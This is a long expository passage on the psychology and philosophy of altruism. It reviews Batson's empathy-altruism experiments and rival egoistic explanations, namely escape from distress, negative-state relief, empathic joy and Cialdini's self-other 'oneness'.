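In other experiments the researchers simply measured what people felt. Participants rated how well words such as "alarmed", "upset" and "troubled" described them, and did the same for words such as "sympathetic", "moved" and "tender". The researchers then grouped participants by which kind of feeling was stronger. According to Batson and Shaw, only those who were mainly distressed helped less when escape was easy. On its own, this evidence is weaker than the evidence from the pill, because people who report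 a lot of tenderness may differ from others in many ways, such as being kinder or more anxious to seem kind.

### Carol's lecture notes

Miho Toi and Batson (1982) studied a more ordinary decision than whether to take an electric shock for a stranger. The encyclopedia article *Empathy altruism* describes how their participants heard a radio-style interview with Carol, a student who had broken her legs in a car accident and fallen so far behind with her work that she might have to drop out of college. The participants then had a chance to help her catch up with her classes.

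To vary concern, the experimenters used a technique Ezra Stotland introduced in 1969. They asked some participants to imagine how Carol felt, and others to stay objective and attend to how the broadcast was made. To vary escape, they told some that Carol would be back in their class, where they would keep seeing her, and others that she would be studying at home. Again, people who felt little concern for Carol helped less if they weren't going to see her, and those who felt a lot helped either way.

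Elaine's observers could escape by leaving the room, whereas Carol's listeners were going to leave anyway, and the experiment varied whether they would meet her afterwards. The Carol experiment seems closer to most real temptations not to help. A man who passes a beggar on holiday won't see him again, but if the beggar is outside his office, he will see him every morning.

People who refused to help Carol and then met her in class might be upset by her crutches, and she might also know that they had refused. So in this version "difficult escape" means facing reproach as well as suffering. This doesn't weaken the result from the crucial cell, where people felt concern, expected never to see Carol and still helped. But the low-concern listeners who expected to see her may have helped in order to avoid an awkward term.

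### Clearly painful shocks

In the third study of a paper published in 1983, Batson and his colleagues tried to make the altruistic pattern disappear. They told participants that the shocks they would have to take were at the highest of four levels, "clearly painful but not harmful". They reasoned that even people who wanted the victim's good for its own sake might want still more to avoid that pain. The pattern did disappear, and people who reported a good deal of concern now behaved as in the first table of predictions, helping if they would otherwise have to watch and leaving if they could.

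It seems odd that the concerned participants disliked the shocks more than they wanted to help, when others like them accepted the shocks if the alternative was only to sit and watch. One answer follows from Batson and Shaw's remark that when one act serves several motives, their strengths should add up. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a *concerned* person has a desire of strength 5 for the victim to be spared and a desire of strength 4 to stop watching, while a *distressed* person doesn't care about the victim but has a desire of strength 8 to stop watching. Mild shocks deter both of them with strength 3 and painful ones with strength 7. Anyone who can leave can stop watching without helping, so only concern then favours helping.

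| | Reason to help | Mild shocks (3) | Painful shocks (7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distressed, can leave | 0 | Leaves | Leaves |
| Distressed, must watch | 8 | Helps | Helps |
| Concerned, can leave | 5 | Helps | Leaves |
| Concerned, must watch | 5 + 4 = 9 | Helps | Helps |

The column for mild shocks matches the altruistic table, and the column for painful shocks matches the egoistic one. People's ultimate desires are the same in both columns. So an egoistic pattern of helping doesn't imply that the helpers are egoists, only that whatever concern they have isn't enough by itself to outweigh the pain of helping.

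An egoist may object that neither pattern can refute a theory that fits both. The objection would be stronger if Batson's team had thought of the explanation after seeing the results, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the team expected those results. Still, a failure to help can never count for much against altruism, because its defenders can always say that helping demanded too much. The evidence for altruism has to come from people who helped when they had no selfish reason to.

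The study also gives some idea of how strong this sort of concern is. These participants would take mild shocks for a stranger they had watched for a few minutes, but many of them left when the shocks were painful. We can't safely infer from this how they would have treated a friend.

### Thoughts that follow people home

In one version of the story about Lincoln and the pig, Lincoln rode on for two miles and still could not stop thinking about it. He had escaped physically, since he could no longer see or hear the pig, but not psychologically. In 1991, Hoffman and the psychologist Harvey Hornstein raised an objection of this kind to Batson's experiments.

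The objection depends on what the helpers believe. The first table of predictions assumes that people expect to feel better once they have left, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the "out of sight, out of mind" assumption. Perhaps it holds for people who feel little concern. But those who feel a lot may expect to keep worrying about Elaine all evening, so leaving would not relieve their distress and they would have to help. Aversive-arousal reduction would then predict what Batson found, a high rate of helping among concerned people whether or not they could leave. To use the encyclopedia's example, hardly anyone believes that he could leave his own mother in grave distress and not be troubled by it afterwards.

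Elaine was a stranger, and participants had known about her for less than an hour. *Premature Release of the Prime*, the chapter in which Batson addresses the objection, cites some research suggesting that physical escape did bring psychological escape in the original experiments. But the objection is plausible enough to need its own test.

Stocks, Lishner and Decker (2009), in *Altruism or psychological escape*, varied how easily people expected to be able to stop thinking about the victim, a young woman called Katie. Some participants expected a memory-training technique to soon erase what they had heard about her, while others expected it to fix the story in their minds. The researchers also varied concern, so they had the same four groups as Batson but with a different kind of escape.

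If concerned people help to avoid being troubled later by memories of the person in need, those who expect to forget should have little reason to help. In both experiments, concerned people who expected to forget still helped at a higher rate than people who felt less concern. This fits the empathy-altruism hypothesis and is hard to reconcile with the defense of egoism that Hoffman and Hornstein had supplied.

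The first of the two experiments also suggested that a wish for psychological escape may be an important motive for helping in its own right, and Stocks and colleagues thought that it deserved more study. It is probably a real motive, since plenty of people have given money to a charity partly to stop thinking about its advertisement. Like the desire to stop watching Elaine, this motive can exist alongside concern, and the experiments suggest that it can't account for all the help.

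Participants may not fully believe a promise that they will forget. Atlantic Books' *Altruism notes Ch12* (2017) says that participants in a test involving Katie can think about her fate later, but that this doesn't affect the result. That seems correct, because what matters is what they expected when they decided, even if they were wrong. But they did have to expect to forget, and an experimenter's assurance about a technique they had never heard of may not have convinced them that they could escape their distress.

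Neither leaving nor forgetting lets a person escape what she feels while deciding whether to help. An egoist could say that someone who feels sorry for Katie agrees to help only to quiet that immediate feeling, without considering how she will feel tomorrow. To test this, an experimenter would need to let her switch the feeling off while the victim was still in front of her, an option that designers could give a machine directly. She might also agree in order to avoid the small shame of saying no, which she would feel at once even if she expected to forget everything within the hour.

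### Escape from blame and guilt

People can escape the sight of suffering more easily than they can escape their reputation or conscience. Perhaps Batson's concerned participants stayed because they expected others to think badly of them for leaving, or expected to think badly of themselves. To explain why *concern* leads to more help, the egoist has to add that people expect more blame, or more guilt, when they neglect someone they feel sorry for. Batson and his colleagues treated these as two further hypotheses and looked for ways to let participants avoid the blame or the guilt without helping.

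Fultz and colleagues (1986) let some participants escape blame by keeping their decisions secret. Participants read notes from Janet Arnold, a lonely first-year student from out of state who hoped to find a friend. They were then unexpectedly invited to join a study of long-term relationships, which would involve spending time with Janet. In the public version, the experimenter knew about Janet's loneliness, and both the experimenter and Janet would learn what the participant decided. In the secret version, Janet's notes came in a sealed envelope, and nobody else would read them. The participant sent the reply in a sealed envelope to a professor who, as far as the participant knew, did not know that Janet needed a friend. If the participant declined, Janet would never learn about the invitation.

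Participants who had imagined how Janet felt offered her more of their time than those who had read her notes objectively, both in secret and in public. If concerned people helped because they feared what others would think, they should have offered no more time than the other group when their offers were secret.

Keeping people's choices private may not stop them from feeling guilty about refusing to help. In three studies published in 1988, Batson and his colleagues tried to give people a good excuse for refusing. They reasoned that most people don't punish themselves if they can avoid noticing that they have done wrong. In one study, the pledge form showed how earlier students had responded to a young woman's request. Some participants saw that five out of seven had agreed to help, and others saw that only two out of seven had. Participants with little concern for her helped less when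 most others had refused, while those with a lot of concern helped at a high rate in both cases.

The best of the three used a qualifying test. Participants could volunteer to take someone's shocks, but they would be allowed to only if they first did well enough on a task. The experimenters told some of them that most students passed and others that most failed. Batson and Shaw say that when the test is hard, people who only want a clear conscience should "take a dive". They can volunteer, then do badly on purpose or not try, and avoid both the shocks and the guilt.

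People with little concern performed worse when they believed the test was hard, while people with a lot of concern performed better. Performance is better evidence of wanting to help than the number of volunteers, because someone who expects to fail the test can volunteer without expecting to have to help, whereas trying hard on the test is useful only to someone who wants to qualify.

Even so, an excuse or an envelope would not hide anything from God, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that many people believe in a being who knows what they do and think, and who rewards or punishes them for it. If they also believe that he is especially displeased when they neglect someone they feel sorry for, they would help Janet in secret for the same selfish reason that others might help her in public. The encyclopedia holds that this hypothesis has to be ruled out before we accept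 altruism as the only remaining explanation. Jasper Mayne asked Hobbes about something similar on the Strand, and three centuries later experimenters have still not created a condition in which believers think God isn't watching. They could partly test the hypothesis by checking whether unbelievers show the same pattern. It is also hard to see why fear of God would make concerned people do better on a hard test than on an easy one, unless they thought he rewarded effort.

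### Evidence about helping and evidence about motives

By 1991 Batson and Shaw counted more than twenty experiments that tested the empathy-altruism hypothesis against selfish explanations, including over half a dozen on escape. In-Mind's *Altruism*, written from Batson's side of the dispute, later put the total at more than thirty. It also quotes a 1990 review that Piliavin, whose work on aversive arousal Batson had been testing, wrote with Hong-Wen Charng. The review describes a "paradigm shift" in the field and says that theory and data had become more compatible with the existence of true altruism.

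But most of these experiments were small, and psychologists became much more worried about small experiments from the 2010s, as attempts to repeat well-known findings failed. McAuliffe and colleagues (2018) therefore ran a large online study with 680 participants and registered their plans in advance so that they couldn't choose a convenient analysis afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes their conclusion that the findings were "unambiguously supportive" of the link between concern and helping.

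They also found that the usual way of producing concern, asking people to imagine how the sufferer felt, didn't clearly raise it above the level in people given no instructions, whereas asking people to stay objective lowered it. So in experiments like the one with Carol, the "high concern" group may have been responding as they normally would, and the instructions may have reduced concern in the "low concern" group. Batson could welcome this, since it suggests that people commonly feel concern for someone in trouble without being prompted.

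The large online study, with 680 participants, makes it much more credible that people who feel concern help more. So does an earlier analysis by Eisenberg and Miller (1987), which found the same association across many studies that measured empathy in different ways. But the selfish explanations predict that association too. Only experiments that also give people another way to end their own distress provide evidence about why they help, and those are older and smaller. The large study doesn't add to that evidence, which includes the results from just eleven women who thought that Elaine was like them and knew that they could go home.

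## Sadness relief and the mood experiments

A woman who watched Elaine take electric shocks and then went home would have got away from the shocks, but she might well have stayed sad. Leaving soon ends the alarm of seeing someone hurt, but people tend to take a low mood with them. So an egoist can accept everything Batson found about escape and still say that the concerned women helped for their own sakes, because they wanted to feel less sad and leaving wouldn't have cheered them up.

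The social psychologist Robert Cialdini and his colleagues began to develop this explanation, negative-state relief, in the 1970s, according to EBSCO's *Altruism, cooperation, and empathy*. The process has these steps:

1. A person becomes sad, perhaps because he has learned of somebody's trouble.
2. He wants to stop being sad.
3. He knows from experience that helping makes him feel better, since it usually brings smiles, thanks and a good opinion of himself.
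4. He compares helping with other things that might cheer him up, and considers what each would cost him.
5. He chooses whichever offers the most cheer for the least trouble.

Cialdini's group wrote in 1987 that helping has "a rewarding component for most normally socialized adults", which implies that people have to learn to find it rewarding. Some evidence from children fits this. Sadness didn't make very young children more helpful, and it made schoolchildren more helpful only if somebody was going to reward them. Sad adults helped even when nobody was going to reward them.

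The sadness at step 1 needn't have anything to do with the person who needs help. A man whose football team has just lost might give up his seat on the bus to a pregnant woman because he wants to feel better. Anger and frustration, by contrast, tend to make people less inclined to help anybody.

### What else would end the feeling

Negative-state relief is easy to confuse with aversive-arousal reduction, because both say that people help in order to stop feeling bad. They differ over what else would do the job. Suppose that a woman watching Elaine is both alarmed and sad:

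| What happens | Does it end her alarm? | Does it lift her sadness? | Is Elaine better off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She takes Elaine's place | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| She goes home | Yes | Probably not | No |
| She gets a pleasant surprise but keeps watching | No | Yes | No |
| The experimenter cancels the shocks | Yes | Perhaps, since it is good news | Yes |

The escape experiments compared people who could go home with people who couldn't, so they tested explanations based on alarm. Telling participants they would soon forget Katie came a little closer to testing explanations based on sadness, but a mood can outlast the memory of what caused it.

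One way to test negative-state relief, based on the table, is to offer people another source of cheer. If they help only to lift their sadness, they should help less when something else has lifted it or is about to. Another way is to convince them that nothing will change their mood for a while. If relief is their only motive, they then have no reason to help, because helping can't cheer them up. Both tests, like the example of Suzie's concert tickets, separate the act from what the person may want from it.

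In 1973 Cialdini, Darby and Vincent put people in a bad mood and later gave them a chance to help someone. In between, half of them received something pleasant. Those who received nothing helped more, apparently because something pleasant can relieve a bad mood just as helping can.

### A drug that freezes moods

It is harder to convince people that their mood can't change. Manucia, Baumann and Cialdini (1984) did it with a placebo. They put participants in a happy, neutral or sad mood and gave them what was supposedly a drug. Half the participants in each mood believed that the drug had temporarily fixed it, so that ordinary events wouldn't alter it. The other half believed that their mood could change as usual. Compared with people in a neutral mood, the others behaved like this:

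| | Believed their mood could change | Believed their mood was fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Sad | Helped more | Did not help more |
| Happy | Helped more | Helped more |

The sad participants helped more only when helping might cheer them up, as the negative-state relief model predicts. The happy ones helped more whether or not helping could affect their mood, so they don't seem to have been trying to prolong it. Manucia and colleagues concluded that sad people help more in order to feel better, while happy people's extra helping is only a side effect of their mood.

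Believing the story about the mood-freezing drug did not make happy participants help less. This makes it less likely that the story reduced helping among sad participants by making them uneasy, because it should then have reduced helping among happy participants too.

It seems that people who are merely sad sometimes help in order to cheer themselves up. Batson can agree, since the experimenters varied how sad people were, not how much they cared about someone in need.

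Even the claim that sadness makes people more helpful is uncertain. Underwood, Berenson and colleagues (1976) collected donations for a well-known charity before and after film showings, and found that sad films led to lower donation rates than neutral ones. They wondered whether this was because sad people notice less of what is around them, but manipulating people's attention made no difference.

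Weyant found in 1978 that a bad mood made people more helpful when helping took little effort and did a lot of good, which may explain part of the conflict. Giving to a collecting tin in a foyer is easy, but donors seldom see what the money does, and people coming out of a sad film can cheer themselves up by going for a drink. They might give less for these reasons, though this is a guess. A theory that can explain both why sad people give more and why they give less needs a way to predict which they will do.

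### Feeling sad and feeling sorry

To challenge Batson, Cialdini had to show that the same thing happens when people feel concern for a sufferer, and Cialdini and colleagues (1987) reported that it does. Participants who took a sufferer's point of view became sadder as well as more concerned. When they believed that their sadness couldn't change, they helped less, despite feeling a lot of concern. Participants' ratings of their own sadness also predicted whether they would help, while their ratings of concern did not. On this account, Batson saw that concerned people help and attributed this to their concern, when the cause was their sadness.

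The result about ratings is weaker than it looks, because "sad" is as ambiguous as Hobbes's "pain". A woman who feels sorry for an orphan is likely to describe herself as both sad and sympathetic, and her sadness may be part of her sympathy. When the experimenter holds one rating constant to see whether the other predicts helping, the result may depend on which word people used more consistently.

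The same difficulty affects *The effects of perspective taking on motivations for helping*, a later paper by Maner, Luce and colleagues, including Cialdini, subtitled "still no evidence for altruism". They examined the link between concern and helping while controlling statistically for a range of non-altruistic motives. This makes sense for motives that are separate from concern, such as a wish for praise. But if sorrow for the sufferer counts as one of the selfish motives, controlling for it also removes some of the concern. Maner and Gailliot (2007), who also controlled for selfish motives, found that concern was still associated with willingness to help a relative, though not a stranger.

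The frozen-mood result doesn't depend on what anybody means by "sad", since it compares people who believed different things about a drug. Batson and Shaw also object that the 1987 experiments contained an accidental distraction. Surprising news about a drug's effect on you tends to turn your attention to yourself. If a participant hears it after she has begun to feel for someone, she may stop thinking about that person, and her concern may fade along with her sadness. Batson and Cialdini would then both expect her to help less.

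### The promise of a better mood

Batson and Shaw think the best test is to tell people, before they decide whether to help, that they will soon have an enjoyable experience either way. Having the experience before the request can distract people, and may also remove their sadness. People who are only promised it are still sad and concerned when they decide, but they expect to feel better soon even if they don't help, so those who want only to feel better can wait.

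Several teams tried to settle the matter in the late 1980s. Schaller and Cialdini (1988) used a promise of this kind and claimed support for negative-state relief, but admitted that their evidence was weak. Batson and Shaw report that the amount of help people offered tended to favor Cialdini's hypothesis, but the pattern was statistically reliable only when the researchers also took account of the time of the semester, an adjustment they thought of afterwards. Batson and Shaw add that the number of people who helped fitted Batson's hypothesis at least as well.

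Adding variables afterwards is risky because there are so many to choose from. If a researcher tries five irrelevant variables in independent tests, each with a one-in-twenty chance of a false positive, at least one will give a false positive about 23 per cent of the time.

Schroeder and colleagues (1988) also tested the two hypotheses against each other and did not find support for negative-state relief. Batson and colleagues (1989) then ran two experiments in which they told some participants that their mood would soon improve. In one, participants could take electric shocks in place of another student of their own sex. In the other, they could give up time to help a young woman struggling to support her brother and sister after their parents had died. In both, people who felt a lot of concern helped more than people who felt little, whether or not they expected to feel better soon even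 if they didn't help.

Save My Exams' *Two Key Studies of Cognitive Theories of Altruism (DP IB Psychology)*, a revision guide, describes the 1989 research as involving 44 psychology students at the University of Kansas, 20 men and 24 women. The experimenters told some students that the video they were about to watch would cause "moderate feelings of depression and sadness", and told others that theirs would lift their mood. This contrast is sharper than one between a treat and no treat. People who expect a gloomy video have more reason to cheer themselves up beforehand, unless they think the video would undo the effect.

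With so few people, though, an experiment can easily miss a real effect. Suppose the promise of a better mood lowers the proportion of concerned people who help from 80 to 60 per cent, which would indicate substantial mood repair. Even if all 44 students had felt concern, with 22 in each group, the usual statistical test would detect the drop less than a third of the time. So the 1989 experiments provide evidence that, among people expecting a better mood, those who feel concern help more than others, but weaker evidence that the promise made no difference to how much concerned people helped.

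An egoist might also say that these people had more than one selfish reason to help. Suppose, again using invented numbers, that a concerned woman's desire to be cheered up has strength 4, her desire to avoid guilt has strength 4, and her reluctance to take the shocks has strength 3. The promised video would remove the first reason and an excuse for refusing would remove the second, but either reason alone is enough to outweigh the shocks. She would help in every experiment that removed only one selfish reason at a time, even if she didn't care about the sufferer at all.

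Batson (2011), quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thought that no combination of the known selfish explanations could account for the evidence. An experiment that removed both selfish reasons for helping at once would make this more convincing. But in the experiments on guilt, a single excuse was enough to reduce helping among people who felt little concern. The egoist therefore has to make the rather specific assumption that concern brings several selfish motives with it, each strong enough to make people help on its own.

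The distraction may well explain much of the conflict between Cialdini's results and Batson's. The clearest result in favour of negative-state relief comes from experiments that contained the distraction, and Schaller and Cialdini got an unreliable result when they used a design meant to avoid it. It would not be surprising if a larger experiment still found some mood repair among people who feel concern. Cialdini and his colleagues later described Batson's account as "easily the most research productive" of those based on empathy, though by then they had found another rival explanation, the feeling of being one with the sufferer.

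### Help for one problem but not another

Dovidio and colleagues (1990) tested negative-state relief without promising anyone a good mood. Participants learned about a young woman with two different problems. The experimenters used Stotland's technique to get some of them to imagine how she felt about one of the problems. Participants then had a chance to help her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, those who had come to feel concern were more likely to help than those who hadn't, but only with the problem that had aroused their concern.

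Suppose the woman has fallen behind with her studies and has also quarrelled with her flatmate, and I have been imagining how worried she is about her exams. If this has made me sad, and I help people because it cheers me up, then helping her make peace with her flatmate should cheer me up almost as much as lending her my notes. She would be just as grateful, and I could think just as well of myself. The mood-repair explanation therefore predicts that I will be more willing than usual to help with either problem. But if I want her to stop worrying about her exams, only lending her my notes would achieve that.

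The result also counts against the idea that imagining someone's feelings just puts people in a kind frame of mind, since that would presumably have extended to both problems.

A defender of negative-state relief could reply that my sadness is about the exams, so helping with them cheers me up more than helping with anything else. This may be true, but it gives up the claim that made the theory different. If a comedy can't relieve my sadness and only an end to this particular trouble can, the sadness resembles the arousal in aversive-arousal reduction, which stops when its source does. That explanation predicts Dovidio's result, but it is open to the challenge from the escape experiments, which negative-state relief avoided.

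The result is also a slight problem for a favourable view of human kindness, because the participants' concern seems to have been limited to one of the young woman's needs. Someone who loved her would want to help with both her exams and her flatmate. The participants' concern could still have been genuine, because wanting someone to be free of one trouble for her own sake is an ultimate desire for her good, though a narrow one.

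### When somebody else solves the problem

Other researchers studied what improved people's moods after someone was helped. Knowing what causes a good mood after helping can be informative, although the mood itself can't show that a person helped in order to feel good. If people feel better because they are proud of having helped, their moods should improve only when they did the helping themselves.

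In one of the 1988 studies, Batson and his colleagues told participants that another person was about to receive electric shocks, and that they could prevent the shocks without giving anything up or taking any risk. Half the participants later learned that, by chance, they wouldn't get the opportunity. Within each group, the experimenters told half that the other person still faced the shocks and half that, by chance, the threat had gone. Participants rated their moods before and after.

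Batson and Shaw report that among people who felt a lot of concern, moods improved more in the three situations where the other person escaped the shocks than in the one where they didn't. It didn't seem to matter who or what caused the escape. If these people had been looking forward to feeling proud of helping, they should have been disappointed to find the problem already solved, but they weren't. People who felt little concern showed no such reliable pattern.

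This is good evidence against pride, and also against the desire to be the one who relieves a friend's suffering, a desire that Stich and colleagues found hard to classify. But it is not evidence against relief-seeking, because a participant distressed by the thought of the shocks would also be delighted to hear that they had been cancelled, no matter who cancelled them. Similarly, the man in the clinic who only wanted quiet would feel better if the nurse calmed the boy before he had finished folding.

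In another of the 1988 studies, Batson's team tried to find out what people were thinking about while they decided whether to help. They used a method that the psychologist J. R. Stroop introduced in the 1930s, in which people name the colour of the ink a word is printed in. People take longer if the word relates to something already on their minds. Participants heard about the young woman who was trying to keep her orphaned brother and sister from being put up for adoption, then did the colour task while they decided. The words related to rewards (PROUD, PRAISE), punishment (GUILT, SHAME), the young woman's situation (ADOPT, TRAGIC), or nothing in particular (CLEAN, EXTRA).

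Among people who felt a lot of concern, those who helped responded more slowly to words about her situation, but not to words about rewards or punishments. So they seem to have been thinking about her and not about their reputations or consciences. But someone who helped to relieve his own distress would also have been thinking about her, because her troubles were upsetting him.

### When help fails

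People often find it comforting to have tried. Batson and Weeks (1996), in *Mood Effects of Unsuccessful Helping*, examined the limits of this comfort. In their first experiment, participants tried to help someone by doing a task and failed. The failure was justified for only some of them, who therefore had no reason to blame themselves.

Participants who felt little concern weren't much bothered when their attempt to help failed through no fault of their own. Those who felt a lot of concern felt worse even then, as Batson and Weeks had predicted. If they had only wanted to think well of themselves, a good excuse should have comforted them too. The result also suggests that the act of helping doesn't by itself repair a concerned person's mood, which is a problem for a version of negative-state relief in which a good deed is rewarding however it turns out.

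Someone who helps in order to relieve his own distress needs the help to work as much as someone who helps out of concern. If a man jingles his keys at a crying baby for ten minutes and the baby keeps crying, having done his best doesn't make him any less irritable.

### Helping for the pleasure of good news

Smith, Keating and Stotland (1989) proposed a selfish motive that fits all these mood results. They argued that a person who feels concern "helps in order to be happy", because he looks forward to sharing the sufferer's joy when the trouble is over. This **empathic joy** doesn't depend on who solved the problem, so a concerned person would be pleased to hear that chance had cancelled the shocks, and disappointed if his own efforts failed. But he can feel this joy only if he finds out that the trouble is over.

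Smith and his colleagues therefore told some participants they would learn how their help had turned out, and others that they wouldn't. If people help for the joy of seeing someone recover, those who feel concern should be no more willing to help than anyone else when they won't learn the result.

The result depends on how one groups the participants. When they are grouped by the instructions they received, the high-concern group helped more than the low-concern group whether or not they expected news, which supports Batson. But the researchers set this result aside because a check failed to show that the instructions had worked. They instead grouped participants by how much more concern than distress each had reported. Concern then made no difference to helping among those who expected no news, which supports empathic joy. Batson and Shaw doubt that the ratings were a valid measure in this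 procedure, but they also place little confidence in their own reading of the experiment. Both sides' doubts are reasonable, because we can't learn what feelings do from instructions that don't change them, and people who report different feelings may differ in other ways too.

Batson and his colleagues replied in 1991 with three experiments in *Empathic joy and the empathy-altruism hypothesis*. The first again varied whether helpers would hear about the person's improvement. In the other two, participants heard about a person in need but could not help her. The experimenters told them that, according to supposed experts, her situation had a 20, 50 or 80 per cent chance of improving substantially by the time of a second interview. Participants then chose whether to hear that interview or one with somebody else.

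People who want to share in someone's joy should choose the second interview more often as joy becomes more likely, since at 20 per cent they would probably hear more misery. But participants who felt a lot of concern showed no steady rise from 20 to 80 per cent, and they were more likely than the others to want to hear from her again. Participants who felt little concern showed some sign of a rise, though it was only marginally significant. That makes sense, since people who don't much care about someone would prefer to hear from her when there is good news. According to the paper, all three experiments fitted the empathy-altruism hypothesis and not empathic joy.

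Still, concerned people may have wanted to hear from her to end their own suspense. If so, they should have been most eager at 50 per cent, where the outcome was hardest to guess, and a test for a steady rise wouldn't detect that peak. Wanting to know how someone is getting on is also different from wanting to help her, since people will follow the news about strangers trapped in a mine for weeks without thinking of sending money.

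## Whether helper and sufferer count as one self

Batson and his critics disagreed about whether the women who offered to take Elaine's shocks wanted to benefit her or themselves, but both sides assumed that these were different aims. Cialdini, Brown and colleagues challenged that assumption in their 1997 paper, *Reinterpreting the Empathy-Altruism Relationship*. They proposed that people who feel for someone also come to see part of themselves in her, which they called **oneness**, "a sense of shared, merged, or interconnected personal identities". On their account, the more a helper merges with the sufferer, the more he helps himself by helping her.

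They called such a helper's motive "nonaltruistic" rather than selfish, because they thought that "selfish" and "selfless" lose their meaning when there is no clear line between self and other. Batson accepted that altruism requires two distinct people, but doubted that anyone loses track of the distinction, except perhaps in mystical states.

Cialdini's group had some evidence that people blur the line between themselves and others. Arthur Aron and his colleagues asked people whether various traits described them, and found that they answered more slowly about traits they did not share with someone close to them. A quiet woman with a loud husband, for example, would take slightly longer to say that she is not loud. Davis and colleagues (1996) found that after taking someone's perspective, people saw more of themselves in that person.

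### Circles and the word "we"

Cialdini and his colleagues also objected that Batson had ruled out selfish motives one at a time, in different situations, so they measured several motives in the same people.

In the first study, 90 students each described someone of their own sex, who was a near stranger from class, an acquaintance, a good friend or a close relative, depending on the student's group. The students then imagined that this person had just been evicted and chose how much help to give, from nothing, through handing over an apartment guide, to letting the person live with them rent-free. Other students had rated how much each option would demand of the helper, and these ratings gave a helping score from 0 to 8.3.

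The students also rated their concern, distress and sadness. Two further items measured oneness. In one, students looked at seven pairs of circles, each overlapping more than the last, and picked the pair that best represented their relationship with the person. In the other, they rated from 1 to 7 how far they would use the word "we" to describe the relationship.

Average helping rose from 1.20 for a near stranger to 6.89 for a relative. Oneness rose from 1.52 to 4.57 and concern from 3.04 to 4.50, but nearly all of the rise in concern came between near strangers and acquaintances.

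In the second study, 74 students imagined that the person they had described had died in an accident, leaving two children without a home. Their options for helping ranged from giving ten dollars to raising the children as their own. The third study had 263 students and used both earlier situations, along with a minor one in which the person needed to make a phone call. The most generous option in the minor situation was to skip class on the day of an exam to drive the person to a phone.

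The table gives the main results, each as the estimated rise in the helping score for one extra point of concern or oneness. The second column of figures adjusts for the students' distress and sadness (and, in the third study, for some selfish motives specific to the situation). The last two columns adjust for all the variables at once.

| Situation | Concern | Concern, allowing for distress and sadness | Concern, allowing for oneness too | Oneness |
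|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eviction (first study) | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.11 | 1.10 |
| Orphans (second study) | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| Phone call (third study) | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Eviction (third study) | 1.09 | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.87 |
| Orphans (third study) | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.36 | 0.79 |

All the figures for oneness were statistically significant, but none of those for concern were once the researchers allowed for oneness. The pattern also held among students in the third study who had described near strangers. This matters because the sufferers in Batson's experiments were nearly always strangers.

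But a non-significant estimate doesn't mean the effect is zero. For the orphans in the second study, the 95 per cent interval around the 0.37 runs from about −0.26 to 1.00, so concern could have had no effect, or an effect larger than the one estimated for oneness. The eviction results give Cialdini much better support.

The orphan scenario is a strange test of oneness. The researchers kept their other measures the same, so the students were apparently rating their oneness with the dead parent. A woman might take in her dead sister's children for her sister's sake, but it is hard to see how this would benefit a self she shared with her sister.

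The students also didn't have to take anybody in. Cialdini and colleagues reply that their students reported as much concern as people in experiments with real requests, and that their results resembled Batson's until they added oneness to the analysis. That is a good answer to the worry that the students felt too little, but it is less reassuring about what they would have done, since people's answers about helping a brother may largely reflect what they think they should do.

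It is also unclear what the circles measure. According to *Self-other overlap*, a paper about willingness to work with people with disabilities, they capture both how close people feel and how much contact they have. If so, the studies may show only that people do more for those they are close to, whether or not they feel tender when they help. A man who lets his brother sleep on the sofa, for example, probably doesn't feel tender about it. This would count against the idea that *empathic concern* explains most help within families, but not against altruism, because the man may want his brother to have somewhere to sleep for his brother's sake.

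### Replies from both sides

Batson and his colleagues replied in the same issue of the journal. They criticised Cialdini's methods and ran two experiments meant to avoid the problems. To measure merging, they asked participants to choose a pair of circles, to rate how similar the person in need was to them, and to rate both themselves and that person on a list of traits. They then calculated the average gap between the two sets of trait ratings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, concern clearly played a role in producing help in both experiments.

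Cialdini was probably right that people who feel more empathy for someone also report more overlap with them on the circles scale. *Distinct effects of empathy on self–other processing* (Lo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Batson's team in which people told to empathise with a fictional character reported more overlap with that character. But this doesn't show that the overlap made anyone help.

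In reply, Neuberg, Cialdini and colleagues (1997) used new data and reanalyses in *Does Empathy Lead to Anything More Than Superficial Helping?* to argue that self-other overlap explains costly help, and that concern alone produces superficial help at best. Even superficial help would refute egoism if it were given for the other person's sake.

Taking electric shocks for Elaine is also hard to call superficial. Cialdini could credit the women's help to oneness where the experimenters made Elaine seem similar to them. The placebo experiment is harder to explain that way, because nothing about Elaine varied. He could still appeal to his suggestion that concern is a signal of oneness. On that view, a woman who notices that she feels tender towards Elaine infers that they must have a bond.

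The 1997 studies compared brothers and friends with strangers, who differ in many ways besides oneness. In 2002, Maner and colleagues instead used instructions to take a sufferer's perspective, as Batson often had. Concern again correlated with helping, but the correlation disappeared when they controlled for oneness and negative feelings. This is better evidence for Cialdini's view, although controlling for oneness may remove some of the concern, as controlling for sadness may.

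Some of the conflict may come from what participants imagined. In *Perspective taking instructions and self-other overlap*, Myers, Laurent and Hodges (2014) report two studies, with 57 and 115 participants. People who imagined themselves in another person's situation reported more overlap between themselves and that person than people who imagined how the other person felt. The paper treats overlap and concern as separate motives for helping. The psychologist Melvin Lerner wrote in 1980 that when we identify with a victim, our kindness is really for "our own sweet, innocent selves". That seems more plausible of people who imagine themselves in the victim's situation than of people who imagine how the victim feels.

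### Saving for old age

Whether or not oneness predicts helping, it counts against altruism only if the helper thinks of himself and the sufferer as one person. "The same" has two meanings here. Two things are **qualitatively identical** if they match in every quality, as two copies of a newspaper can. **Numerical identity** means being one and the same thing, which the two copies are not, since someone can throw one away and still read the other.

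The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with Sophia, who at thirty saves a large sum for herself at seventy. Old Sophia may have different tastes, opinions and friends, but she and young Sophia are numerically the same person. So if young Sophia's ultimate aim is to make old Sophia comfortable, her motive is egoistic. But a woman who gives her savings to her identical twin is helping somebody else, however alike they are.

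So a test of merging bears on egoism only if it shows that helpers take themselves to be *numerically* identical with the people they help. According to the encyclopedia, none of the four tests that Cialdini and Batson used provides such evidence. Similarity and trait ratings measure how alike two people seem, and it is far from clear what the circles and the "we" item measure. If anything, "we" suggests that the speaker has two people in mind, since someone who really believed that she and her friend were one person would say "I".

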